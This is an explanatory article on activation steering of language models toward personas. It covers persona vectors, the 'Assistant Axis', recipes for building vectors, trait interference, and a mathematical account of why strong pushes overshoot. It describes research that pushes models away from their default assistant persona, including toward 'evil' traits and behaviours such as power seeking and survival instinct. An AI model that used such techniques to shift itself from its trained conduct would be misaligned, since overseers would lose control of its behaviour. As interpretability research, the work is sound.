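# Steering a language model toward a persona with an activation vector, and what happens when the push is too strong

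## What it means to push a model toward a persona

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, computing long lists of numbers to choose each piece. Steering adds another list, prepared in advance, to those the model has just computed. Researchers have used it to make answers more flattering, less toxic or more like the speech of a particular character, without retraining the model or rewording the question. A model's persona is the character its answers express. Chat models have a default persona, the helpful AI assistant that their developers trained them to play, which researchers call the Assistant.

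Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, steered Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba. They told the model that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When pushed away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, "a seasoned software developer and debugger with over a decade of experience". When pushed further in the same direction, it called itself C-17 and its prose turned mystical: "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code".

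The three answers differed only in the size of the push. The smaller push produced a debugger with a name and a past, which a writer of role-play games might want. The larger push still produced readable English on roughly the right subject, but the character was no longer the one in the instruction.

Lu and colleagues chose these replies as illustrations. Their test used 50 roles, four instructions for each role and five questions such as "Who are you?". A judge model, which is a second language model that scores answers against a written rubric, sorted the replies. In all three models they tried, pushing away from the Assistant produced more replies in the voice of invented characters, and extreme pushes produced theatrical or mystical prose. Qwen's characters were mostly human, while Google's Gemma 2 27B tended to use nonhuman names. None of the three was a frontier model, and the team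 switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning mode.

### Tokens, layers and activations

The push acts on lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Braun (2026) traces this process in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A program cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary, so "cat" might be number 1777. The model then looks up a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, which changes the numbers in the list but not its length. The word "bank" starts with the same list whether the sentence is about rivers or money, but the two lists differ after some layers.

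An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each activation has 768 numbers and there are 12 layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers.

Layers do not overwrite the activation. They add to it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

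h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the activation that enters the layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the result. The running total is called the residual stream. Steering papers commonly take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Intervening at a single layer can have a large effect because anything added to the stream at layer 32, for example, is part of the input to layer 33 and stays in the stream for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

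At the top of the stack the model turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If s(z) is the score of token z, its probability is

p(z) = exp(s(z)) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

The program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. So steering affects the choice of word only by changing the probabilities. In the debugger case, the push must have made "Qwen" less probable where a name was due, and other names more probable. Once "Alex" is in the text, the model computes every later token from text that includes it, which reinforces the effect.

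### Directions as carriers of concepts

A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and the difference between two such points is a direction with a length. The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's chat models. Around 2013, researchers noticed that taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The general claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

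The linear representation hypothesis has both supporting evidence and counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists studies that found directions for concepts including sentiment, refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political leaning. It also lists studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a spiral. These counterexamples rule out the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of those concepts. The survey proposes replacing both versions with claims about one concept in one model, at one layer, on one set of data.

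A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much such details matter. Researchers tried to read the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted for the purpose. The probe was right 62 to 75% of the time when it had to tell black pieces from white, but 99% of the time when it had to tell "my" pieces from "yours". The information had been there as a direction all along, but in terms of "mine" and "yours", which the researchers had not thought of at first.

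A successful probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, and the model might never use it. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and observing the output. For this reason, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, consider their results stronger evidence than probing, though only for the contexts they examined.

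Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the Assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed", even though their pushes along one such direction had consistent effects. Steering can work even if the assumption is wrong, because it needs only a direction along which movement has roughly the wanted effect over some useful range. Braun notes that partial fits of this kind are often enough. He also warns that past some point, which differs by model, moving further along the direction may add little meaning.

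### The steering equation

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the whole intervention in one line:

h ← h + αv

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". h is the activation in the residual stream at the chosen layer. The steering vector v is a fixed direction in the same space, so it has as many numbers as h. The steering strength α is a number that multiplies v before the addition, and a negative α pushes h in the opposite direction.

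In a made-up example, the activation has three numbers, h = (3, 4, 0), and the steering vector is v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). With α = 2, steering adds 2v to h, and the model continues from (3, 5.2, 1.6). The first number doesn't change because v is 0 there, and the other two change in proportion to v. An activation's projection on a direction measures how far it extends along that direction. Here the projection on v rises from 2.4 to 4.4, an increase equal to α because v has length 1.

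Researchers call v a persona vector when it is the average difference between a model's activations in a persona and out of it. The debugger experiment used a similar vector, the Assistant Axis, which points from the average role-played character to the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues pushed the model backwards along this axis, at a middle layer and every token.

On its own α says little about how hard a push is, because steering vectors differ in length. Turner and colleagues describe strengths below 15 as typical for their vectors. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked mostly with 1 and 2. Nobody can tell from these figures who pushed harder. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling their pushes to the average length of the residual stream at the same layer, which they measured on a large collection of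 chat conversations. The useful quantity is this ratio, the relative strength:

relative strength = length of αv / typical length of h

In the invented example αv has length 2 and h has length 5, so if that h is typical the relative strength is 0.4.

Steering is one of three common ways to change a model's behaviour. Prompting changes the text that the model reads. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again. Steering changes the activations without changing the text or the weights, and the change lasts only while the program keeps adding the vector.

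Turner and colleagues see a practical advantage in steering because α can take any value, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not. But steering requires reading and altering the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet generally did not allow when Turner and colleagues wrote. Prompting and steering can also be combined, as in the debugger case, where the prompt supplied the role and steering controlled how completely the model took it on. Panickssery and colleagues measured the combination on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. On questions about accepting correction from its developers, the model gave the compliant answer a probability of 0.57 by default, 0.79 with an encouraging prompt, and 0.93 with both the prompt and the vector. On sycophancy questions, the vector added nothing to the prompt's effect (0.67 with the prompt, 0.63 with both).

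### Measuring the persona and the damage

Judging a push takes at least two measurements, because a model can move toward a persona and become less coherent at the same time. One is the trait score, which measures how strongly an answer shows the persona. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini assign this score, from 0 to 100. They tested six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and a chronically helpless "loser", with 200 answers per persona and five repetitions.

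The coherence score (Izawa and colleagues write "coherency") rates how clear and consistent an answer is, on the same scale. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) prints a full rubric for it. A score of 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means the answer rambles, and 100 means it shows a clear understanding of the question and contains no hallucinations. Under this rubric, the judge ignores whether the answer is correct, so a nasty or false reply can still earn full marks. A judge could read the clause on hallucinations either way for Alex Carter, because his decade of experience is invented but is also what the role calls for. Coherence scores are hard to compare unless their rubrics match.

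Both scores are based on the text. Activations can also be informative, because when a model behaves in a given way without intervention, its activations stay within a limited part of the space, called its activation region for that behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that activations stayed in the Assistant's range during ordinary conversations about code. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the team work, uses the term "normal range" in its summary of the study. A steering vector can move an activation out of that range, and the equation doesn't guarantee that the activation will land in another region that occurs without steering.

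Overshoot is steering so strong that the quality of the text, its relevance to the question or the persona itself gets worse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that, for most personas, the trait score rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The reply from C-17 is overshoot, although its sentences are grammatical. The judge in that experiment had a separate label for nonsense, so mystical answers and nonsense counted as different outcomes.

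### How the method developed

The term "steering vector" in this literature goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). They tested whether a vector could make GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. For each target sentence, they started with a vector of random numbers and adjusted it step by step so that adding it to the model's activations would give the sentence a high probability. This recovered the targets almost perfectly when they added the vector at the middle layers, but mostly failed when they added it at the input.

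They then averaged such vectors over 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and used the difference between the two averages to change a sentence's sentiment. One of their examples is an early case of overshoot. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, "the taste is excellent!" did not change. At 1.5 the output was "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". At 2.0 it was fluent again, reading "the taste is unpleasant." The output did not get steadily worse in this example, but they reported that higher strengths generally reduced fluency and made words repeat.

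Turner and colleagues get the vector without searching for it. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. With that vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. The published examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team tried many prompt pairs and printed the most compelling of three completions for each.

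A vector computed from a single pair of prompts captures many incidental differences between them as well as the intended concept. Panickssery and colleagues (also cited as Rimsky) objected that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over hundreds of paired examples and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, and explained the merits of a balanced diet with the vector subtracted. Larger multipliers made free-form answers worse, according to both the judge model and human readers, so the team restricted the range it used.

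Writing contrasting examples by hand was still slow. Chen and colleagues (2025) automated it to produce what they named persona vectors. As Izawa and colleagues describe the procedure, it uses five pairs of instructions, one in each pair meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it, and 20 questions likely to reveal the trait. A language model can write the instructions and questions from a description of the trait, so a new persona requires little more than a new description. Lu and colleagues adapted the approach to 275 characters, from editor to leviathan, and obtained the Assistant Axis by comparing those characters with the default Assistant.

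## Building the vector from answers in and out of character

Chen and colleagues automated a method that compares a model's answers to the same questions when it is told to play a persona and when it is told not to. Getting good answers to compare takes most of the work. Izawa and colleagues print their prompts, so a reader can follow the method line by line.

### The recipe

The builder starts with the five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's first message. In one pair for the humorous persona, the first prompt tells the model to answer like a stand-up comedian who wants laughs, and the second tells it to answer like a professional assistant who doesn't try to entertain. Using five pairs reduces the effect of quirks in any one wording. A vector built from the comedian prompt alone might include a lot of stage patter that has little to do with humour in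 general.

The 20 questions should let the model show the persona without asking for it. Lu and colleagues, who used similar methods on a larger scale, included "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" because an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer it differently. The model answers every question under every prompt, which gives 5 × 2 × 20 = 200 answers. Izawa and colleagues kept another 20 questions for testing, so that they did not judge a vector on the questions used to build it.

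Some of the 200 answers will miss the persona. Chat models often refuse to play an evil character, and a refusal is a poor example of evil. A judge model therefore gives each answer a trait score or marks it as a refusal. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps an answer to an in-character prompt only if it scores above 50, and an answer to an out-of-character prompt only if it scores below 50.

It is unclear how far to trust the judge near that cutoff. Izawa and colleagues showed three people pairs of answers and asked which one displayed more of the persona. The people agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time, but the pairs were easy to tell apart, since each matched an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. *What Can We Actually Steer?* raises another worry, that a judge may prefer exaggerated answers to subtle ones. That worry was about scoring steered text, but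 a filter with the same bias would discard the subtle answers, and the vector would be built from the exaggerated ones.

The rest is arithmetic. For each answer that survives, average the activations over all its tokens at one layer. Then average over the answers, separately for the two sets, and subtract:

v = average(in character) − average(out of character)

Averaging within each answer first gives a long answer the same weight as a short one. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages over only the tokens that come after the reasoning. Each layer has its own activations, so the method produces one vector per layer, and the builder has to choose among them.

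### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that rises with humour and one that depends on the topic. Real activations don't separate the two this neatly. The model answers a question about recycling and a question about a missed deadline, each once with humour and once without. Its humorous answer on recycling has two tokens, with activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). The other three answers have the averages shown here.

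| Question | Humorous prompt | Serious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | (5, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Missed deadline | (7, 6) | (3, 6) |
| Average | (6, 4) | (2, 4) |

The vector is (6, 4) − (2, 4) = (4, 0). The topic cancels because both sets of answers are to the same questions, which is why the questions are reused.

Suppose the model ignored the humorous prompt on the missed deadline and gave a serious answer, with average (3, 6). If the builder keeps that answer, the in-character average drops to (4, 4) and the vector to (2, 0), which has the right direction but half the length. If the builder discards it, (5, 2) is the only humorous answer left, and the vector becomes (3, −2), which is longer than (2, 0) but points partly toward recycling. Also discarding the answer to the serious prompt on the deadline restores (4, 0). With 200 answers, losing one hardly matters. But when a model refuses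 to play the persona on one kind of question, it may be safer to also drop the out-of-character answers to those questions.

### A map of 275 characters

To study how a model's personas relate to one another, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and obtained five system prompts for each, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 in total.

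This time no prompt told the model to stay out of a role. The judge sorted the answers into three groups: those that fully played the role, those that showed some of it while still identifying as an AI, and those that did not play it. The team averaged the activations for the first two groups separately and kept a role only if at least one of those groups had ten or more answers. One role could therefore give two role vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and the total number of vectors ranged from 377 for Llama to 463 for Qwen. Each role vector is an average activation, so it marks a location. Subtracting the average of all the role vectors turns it into a direction from the typical character toward the particular one.

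To simplify several hundred points in a space with thousands of dimensions, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Explaining 70% of the variance between roles took 4 of these components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. A handful of directions therefore accounts for most of the differences between roles such as a bard, a consultant and a swarm, at least in Gemma and Qwen.

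The 70% refers only to differences between role averages. When the team measured activations on 18,777 ordinary chat answers, the components of this persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance. The rest probably reflects the answers' topics and sentence structure.

The first component has much the same meaning in all three models. Fantastical or unruly characters (bard, trickster, ghost) lie toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. The roles' positions along it have a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs roughly from collective beings, such as a hive, to individuals, while in Gemma it runs roughly from informal to systematic roles.

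To place the default Assistant on this map, the team had each model answer the 240 questions with four bland system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt. For each component, they then placed the average of these answers on a scale from 0, for the role at one extreme, to 1, for the role at the other. On the first component the Assistant was near one extreme, 0.03 from the edge. On the other nine of the top ten components it was closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge.

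That result suggested the Assistant Axis, which the team computed by subtraction at every layer:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

Averaging over the roles removes most of what is specific to pirates or accountants and keeps what full role-play has in common. The axis and the first component are close but not identical. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Both worked equally well for the team's interventions, but the team recommends the subtraction because the first component of another model may not separate the Assistant from other characters. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) supports this caution, since the directions of greatest variance did not work for steering in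 its experiments.

The map depends on the list of roles. A list with more monsters and fewer office workers would move the average role, and therefore the axis. But the geometry does not seem to come from chat training. Lu and colleagues fed the same answers through the base version of Gemma, which has not had that training, and each role's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the chat version.

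### Subtracting the opposite or the default

The recipe doesn't specify what "out of character" means. Izawa and colleagues call the second prompt of each pair neutral, but most of these prompts require the opposite trait. Those paired with the passionate prompts require a "cool, detached voice" and "clinical, impersonal diction", and those paired with the prompts for the helpless "loser" require confidence and proactive plans. When Lu and colleagues repeated their mapping with 240 traits in place of roles, they used a template with instructions for the language model writing the prompts to make each negative one require the opposite behaviour. The Assistant Axis, by contrast, uses the model's default as one side of the comparison.

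Write p for the average activation in the persona, d for the default and n for the opposite. Then

p − n = (p − d) + (d − n)

The first bracket is the step from the default to the persona, which is all that a comparison with the default would capture. The second is the step from the opposite to the default. For an evil persona, the second step should be short because a chat model is kind by default, so the two methods should give similar vectors. For a passionate persona, the default is somewhere between the extremes, so the opposed vector also includes the step from clinical prose to ordinary prose. This makes the vector longer and may change its direction.

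The second bracket matters most when the default model already has the trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the recipe to build a vector for each end of the Big Five, the scales psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The trait score for "dependable" was 93.5 without steering and 92.7 with the vector added at a strength of 2, so adding it did not help. Subtracting it at a strength of 1 lowered the score to 68.9. If p and d are nearly the same, the vector is almost entirely the difference between default and careless answers, and adding it does little to a model that is not careless. Building the vector from p − d instead would not help, because that difference would be close to zero and mostly noise.

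*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found the same pattern in an audit of 53 traits in two open-weight models. In one model, raising the strength from 0 to 2.5 increased the score for "hyperbolic" by 42 points and for "impolite" by 41, averaged over the layers tested, while the score for "respectful" fell by 1.6. Another group of traits, which the audit calls policy-constrained, were neither present by default nor easy to bring out. For example, the score for "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at a strength of 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. A builder can therefore follow the recipe faithfully and still get a vector that does very little, so it helps to check the unsteered trait score before blaming the method.

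### Which answers to average

The vector is a difference of averages, so the damage from bad examples is partly predictable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the 800 contrasting pairs used to build each vector. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct. Corrupting up to 10 or 20% of the pairs did little harm in most cases. Beyond that, the effect depended on the kind of error.

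A little algebra shows why. Let v be the clean vector and ε the share of bad pairs. The expected result is then:

- pairs with their labels swapped: (1 − 2ε)v
- pairs of random text: (1 − ε)v
- pairs that display another behaviour, whose own vector is w: (1 − ε)v + εw

Swapping a fifth of the labels shortens the vector by 40% but leaves its direction unchanged. The same share of random text shortens it by 20%. The measurements of Anderson and colleagues are consistent with both kinds of error mainly shortening the vector, and with swapped labels shortening it more. Raising the steering strength can make up for the lost length. Consistent examples of another behaviour are worse because they change the vector's direction, which adjusting the strength cannot correct. In the two-dimensional example, with v = (4, 0) and w = (0, 4), a fifth of such pairs gives (3.2, 0.8), so every push toward humour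 also pushes somewhat toward the other behaviour.

For persona work, this suggests that an occasional refusal that slips past the judge is a small problem, and a regular side effect of the prompts is a larger one. If every "evil" answer is also theatrical, theatricality becomes part of the vector, and a judge that scores only evil won't catch it. Anderson and colleagues also tried a robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. This undid most of the damage, but was less reliable when the unwanted behaviour resembled the intended one, as power seeking resembles wealth seeking (cosine similarity 0.77). A robust average could not remove theatricality shared by all the answers, because no answer would stand out.

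Clean examples can also differ in how well they suit the model. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking them from the data used to fine-tune the model. The team tested refusal of harmful requests, not personas, and read the activation at the last token of the prompt. They used Tülu 3 8B because its fine-tuning data are public. They built one vector from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each. They then measured how often a vector could, at some strength, flip the model's response in the intended direction without ruining the text. The three datasets from Tülu's own training scored 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92, and the other four scored 0.98, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.73.

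The three datasets used to train Tülu did better on it than the other four on average (0.96 against 0.89), though one of the four beat two of the three. The same three also did better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by a wider margin (0.91 against 0.82), even though Llama's developers used none of the seven, as far as is known. The three may simply be better sets of examples. Either way, the choice of data mattered a good deal, since the worst set flipped about a quarter fewer responses than the best. The persona recipe avoids part of this problem because the model writes its own examples, but that leaves open how many it should write. *What Can We Actually Steer?* includes tests of data size and of how well the two sets of activations separate.

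### A vector made for one character and used on another

Most builders extract a trait vector from a model in its default state and then apply it wherever they need the trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tests this practice by extracting the vectors again while a prompt has the model playing another persona. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, is then materially different, and the differences are consistent across traits and personas. They also affect how the model behaves when steered with the vectors and how well the vectors work as probes for detecting a trait.

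Anyone who wants an assertive pirate has a straightforward remedy, which is to put the pirate instruction into both prompts of each pair and vary only the assertiveness:

v = average(assertive pirate) − average(unassertive pirate)

The pirate part cancels, as the topic did in the two-dimensional example, leaving assertiveness as this model represents it in a pirate. The remedy requires a new extraction for each character, and it doesn't help when the persona changes during a conversation without anyone asking for it. A vector extracted from the default Assistant to detect or correct bad behaviour may then work worst when the model has moved furthest from the Assistant.

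Averaging over many characters does not obviously solve the problem. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* built Big Five vectors by combining many questionnaire items and characters, but steering with them worked only in some contexts. One possible reason given in the paper is that combining them produces an "average personality" that may not correspond to anything definite in the model. The difference between two averages is also a straight line, while the activations that make up a persona may form a curved set.

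### Overlap between traits

Many users will want several traits at once, such as outgoing and compassionate. The obvious method is to add the two vectors, but this gives full control only if the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles) and the model's behaviour follows their geometry.

Overlap between two steering vectors changes the size of the combined push as well as its content. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and each is added at a strength of 2, the projection on the first direction rises by 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, instead of the 2 the user asked for. The combined push has a length of about 3.5, compared with 2.8 for orthogonal vectors. Two strengths that are safe separately may therefore overshoot when combined.

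Feng and colleagues describe their Big Five vectors as approximately orthogonal and say that ordinary arithmetic works on them. To test this, they turned a standard personality questionnaire into scenarios, let the steered model respond, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the responses from 1 to 5. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On PersonalityBench, an outside test, their method scored 9.60, nearly the same as fine-tuning at 9.61. They also report correlations between supposedly separate traits, such as nervous and careless, which they attribute to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. They consider these side effects predictable enough that the arithmetic still works.

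Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, reached a less encouraging result with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They pushed each model up and down along each of the five traits and measured the change in all five, also on a scale from 1 to 5. On Llama, pushing openness moved openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. They then made the vectors almost exactly orthogonal and repeated the test. The table gives the Llama results to one decimal place. Each figure is the score after an upward push minus the score after a downward push.

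| Trait pushed | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −3.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | −2.0 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −1.6 | −3.1 | −2.5 | 3.3 |

The openness vector moved extraversion slightly more than it moved openness. If the traits were independent, every number off the diagonal would be near zero. Setting the vectors at right angles did not separate the behaviours, and it reduced fluency compared with the unadjusted vectors. With a cruder correction, which removes from each vector whatever it shares with the ones before it, pushing Llama toward conscientiousness lowered that trait by 3 points.

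Bhandari and colleagues conclude that pushing a model on one trait moves it along a broader social dimension, making it more open, agreeable and outgoing and less neurotic all at once. Two features of the study may exaggerate this overlap. The pushes changed scores by around 3 points out of a possible 4, driving the model close to the extremes, and gentler pushes might have separated the traits better. The judge may also have rated a warm, lively answer as both open and agreeable, much as a person would.

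The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Feng and colleagues mainly checked that the intended traits changed. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both traits, but this is weak evidence that the vectors are independent, because overlapping vectors would do the same. On Ministral, the extraversion vector alone raised agreeableness by 3.3 points. The subtraction is better evidence, because agreeableness fell while extraversion stayed high, which a single social dimension could not produce. Most likely, trait vectors can be combined, but each also changes other traits somewhat.

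*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also found that simply adding several trait vectors made them interfere destructively, and it offers a way to reduce the interference. Its method fits the vectors one after another, each on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. The paper reports independent control of all Big Five traits, but it has not tested models of 70 billion parameters or more. Bhandari and colleagues instead changed the angles between finished vectors, which may be why their correction achieved less. Any of these methods can be checked as in the table, by pushing one trait and scoring the others as well.

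## Why a small push helps and a large one overrides the prompt

A persona vector gives the direction in which to steer a model but not the strength, α, which builders have mostly chosen by trial and error. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 and Mistral models toward concepts such as humour and truthfulness. They found that the probability of a concept appearing followed an S-shaped curve as α increased, and that the model's error in predicting text grew roughly as α². Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain both patterns in their 2026 ICML paper, which they describe as the first mathematical analysis of steering strength.

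The analysis uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the token and grows or shrinks exponentially with the steering strength α, and most of the results follow from this.

### A model without layers

The simplified model, called the unconstrained features model, comes from *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024). It stores one activation h for every context, meaning the text so far, and one list of weights for every token, with no attention or stack of layers. To get a token's score, usually called its logit, the model multiplies each number in h by the matching weight for that token and adds up the results. Training can set each stored activation to whatever predicts the next token best. The model leaves out so much because large models are flexible enough to fit almost any training text,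 so how they reach an activation may not matter for every question. As in real models, contexts that lead to similar sets of next words end up with similar activations.

The training text is artificial too. Its tokens fall into separate concepts of equal size, such as three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, as "aab" does, but the next token can come from any concept. A token has one fixed probability after any context from its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after any other context. Finally, the model is assumed to have learned these probabilities perfectly. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained such a model, it came close, with an error of 1.3318 against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

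In this setting, a persona is a set of words. The steering vector is the difference between the average activation over a set P of contexts from the target concept and the average over a set N of other contexts.

### What the vector adds to each score

Scores are weighted sums, so adding αv to an activation adds α times the score of v itself. The score of v for a given token is the token's average score in P minus its average score in N. After perfect training, a score equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and such constants cancel when the model turns scores into probabilities. What remains is a number for each token z:

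M(z) = average of log p(z) over P − average of log p(z) over N

M(z), which the paper calls the log-odds of the token, measures how much more probable the token is in the persona's contexts than in the others. A token with M = 1 is typically e ≈ 2.7 times as probable in the persona's contexts, one with M = 0 is equally probable in both, and one with M = −1 is 1/e ≈ 0.37 times as probable.

Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the score of each token, and the probabilities become

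steered p(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / (sum of p exp(αM) over all tokens)

The prompt affects this formula only through p(z), which stays fixed as α changes. The factor exp(αM(z)) depends only on the vector and the strength. However strongly the prompt favours one token, a token with a higher M becomes more likely once α is large enough.

To see the scale of α, suppose P and N contain one context each, and the prompt is the context in N. At α = 1, steering adds exactly the difference between the two stored activations, so the model predicts as it would after the context in P. At α = 2, steering moves the activation twice as far, to a point that the trained model might not reach from any context.

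### Three greetings

In this invented example, a chat model with a vocabulary of only three words is about to greet a user. Without steering, "hello" has a probability of 0.90, "ahoy" 0.08 and "arr" 0.02. A pirate vector gives them M values of −1, 1 and 2. At α = 1, steering multiplies the three probabilities by e⁻¹, e and e², which gives 0.331, 0.217 and 0.148. Dividing each by their sum, 0.696, turns them back into probabilities.

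| α | hello | ahoy | arr | Both pirate words | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| 4 | about 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 | about 1 | 1.93 |

At α = 2, the model nearly always greets like a pirate, with either "ahoy" or "arr". At α = 4, it almost always says "arr". "Ahoy" is also a pirate greeting, but it has lost most of its probability to "arr", which is even more typical of pirates.

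The last column explains why. The rate at which a token's probability changes as α grows is

rate of change of p(z) = p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current, steered probability. A token gains as long as its M is above that average. But the average itself keeps rising, because steering keeps moving probability toward tokens with high M. (Its rate of change is the variance of M, which cannot be negative.) "Ahoy" has M = 1, so it peaks when the average reaches 1. In the example this happens when e³ᵅ = 90, or α ≈ 1.5, and "ahoy" then has a probability of 0.37.

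The same argument works for a vocabulary of any size. As α increases from very negative to very positive, the average M climbs from the lowest value in the vocabulary to the highest. It passes the M of each token in between exactly once, so the probability of each of these tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest M become steadily more likely over the whole range, and only those with the lowest M become steadily less likely. Some tokens peak at a negative α, so a positive push only makes them less likely.

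Under the assumptions about the training text, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. Other tokens therefore peak earlier than target tokens. In the example, a rare neutral word with M = 0, say "hey", would peak at α ≈ 0.8, at about one and a half times its original probability. It rises at first because the probability of "hello" falls faster than the probability of the pirate words rises. By α = 2, "hey" would fall to a little over half its original probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use "sweet spot" for the range of strengths in which unrelated words are already becoming less likely and the persona still has some vocabulary left.

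The strength at which "ahoy" peaks depends on the prompt. If the user has already written like a pirate, the starting probabilities might be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 instead. With the same vector, "ahoy" then peaks at α ≈ 0.5, and at α = 1.5 "arr" has a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.42 after the first prompt. A strength that works in a neutral conversation can therefore be too strong in one that already leans toward the persona.

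### The persona's share of the probability

The two pirate words together follow a smoother course than either does alone, from 0.10 to 0.52, 0.93 and nearly 1. Let F be the total probability of the target concept. Then

rate of change of log(F / (1 − F)) = average M inside the concept − average M outside it

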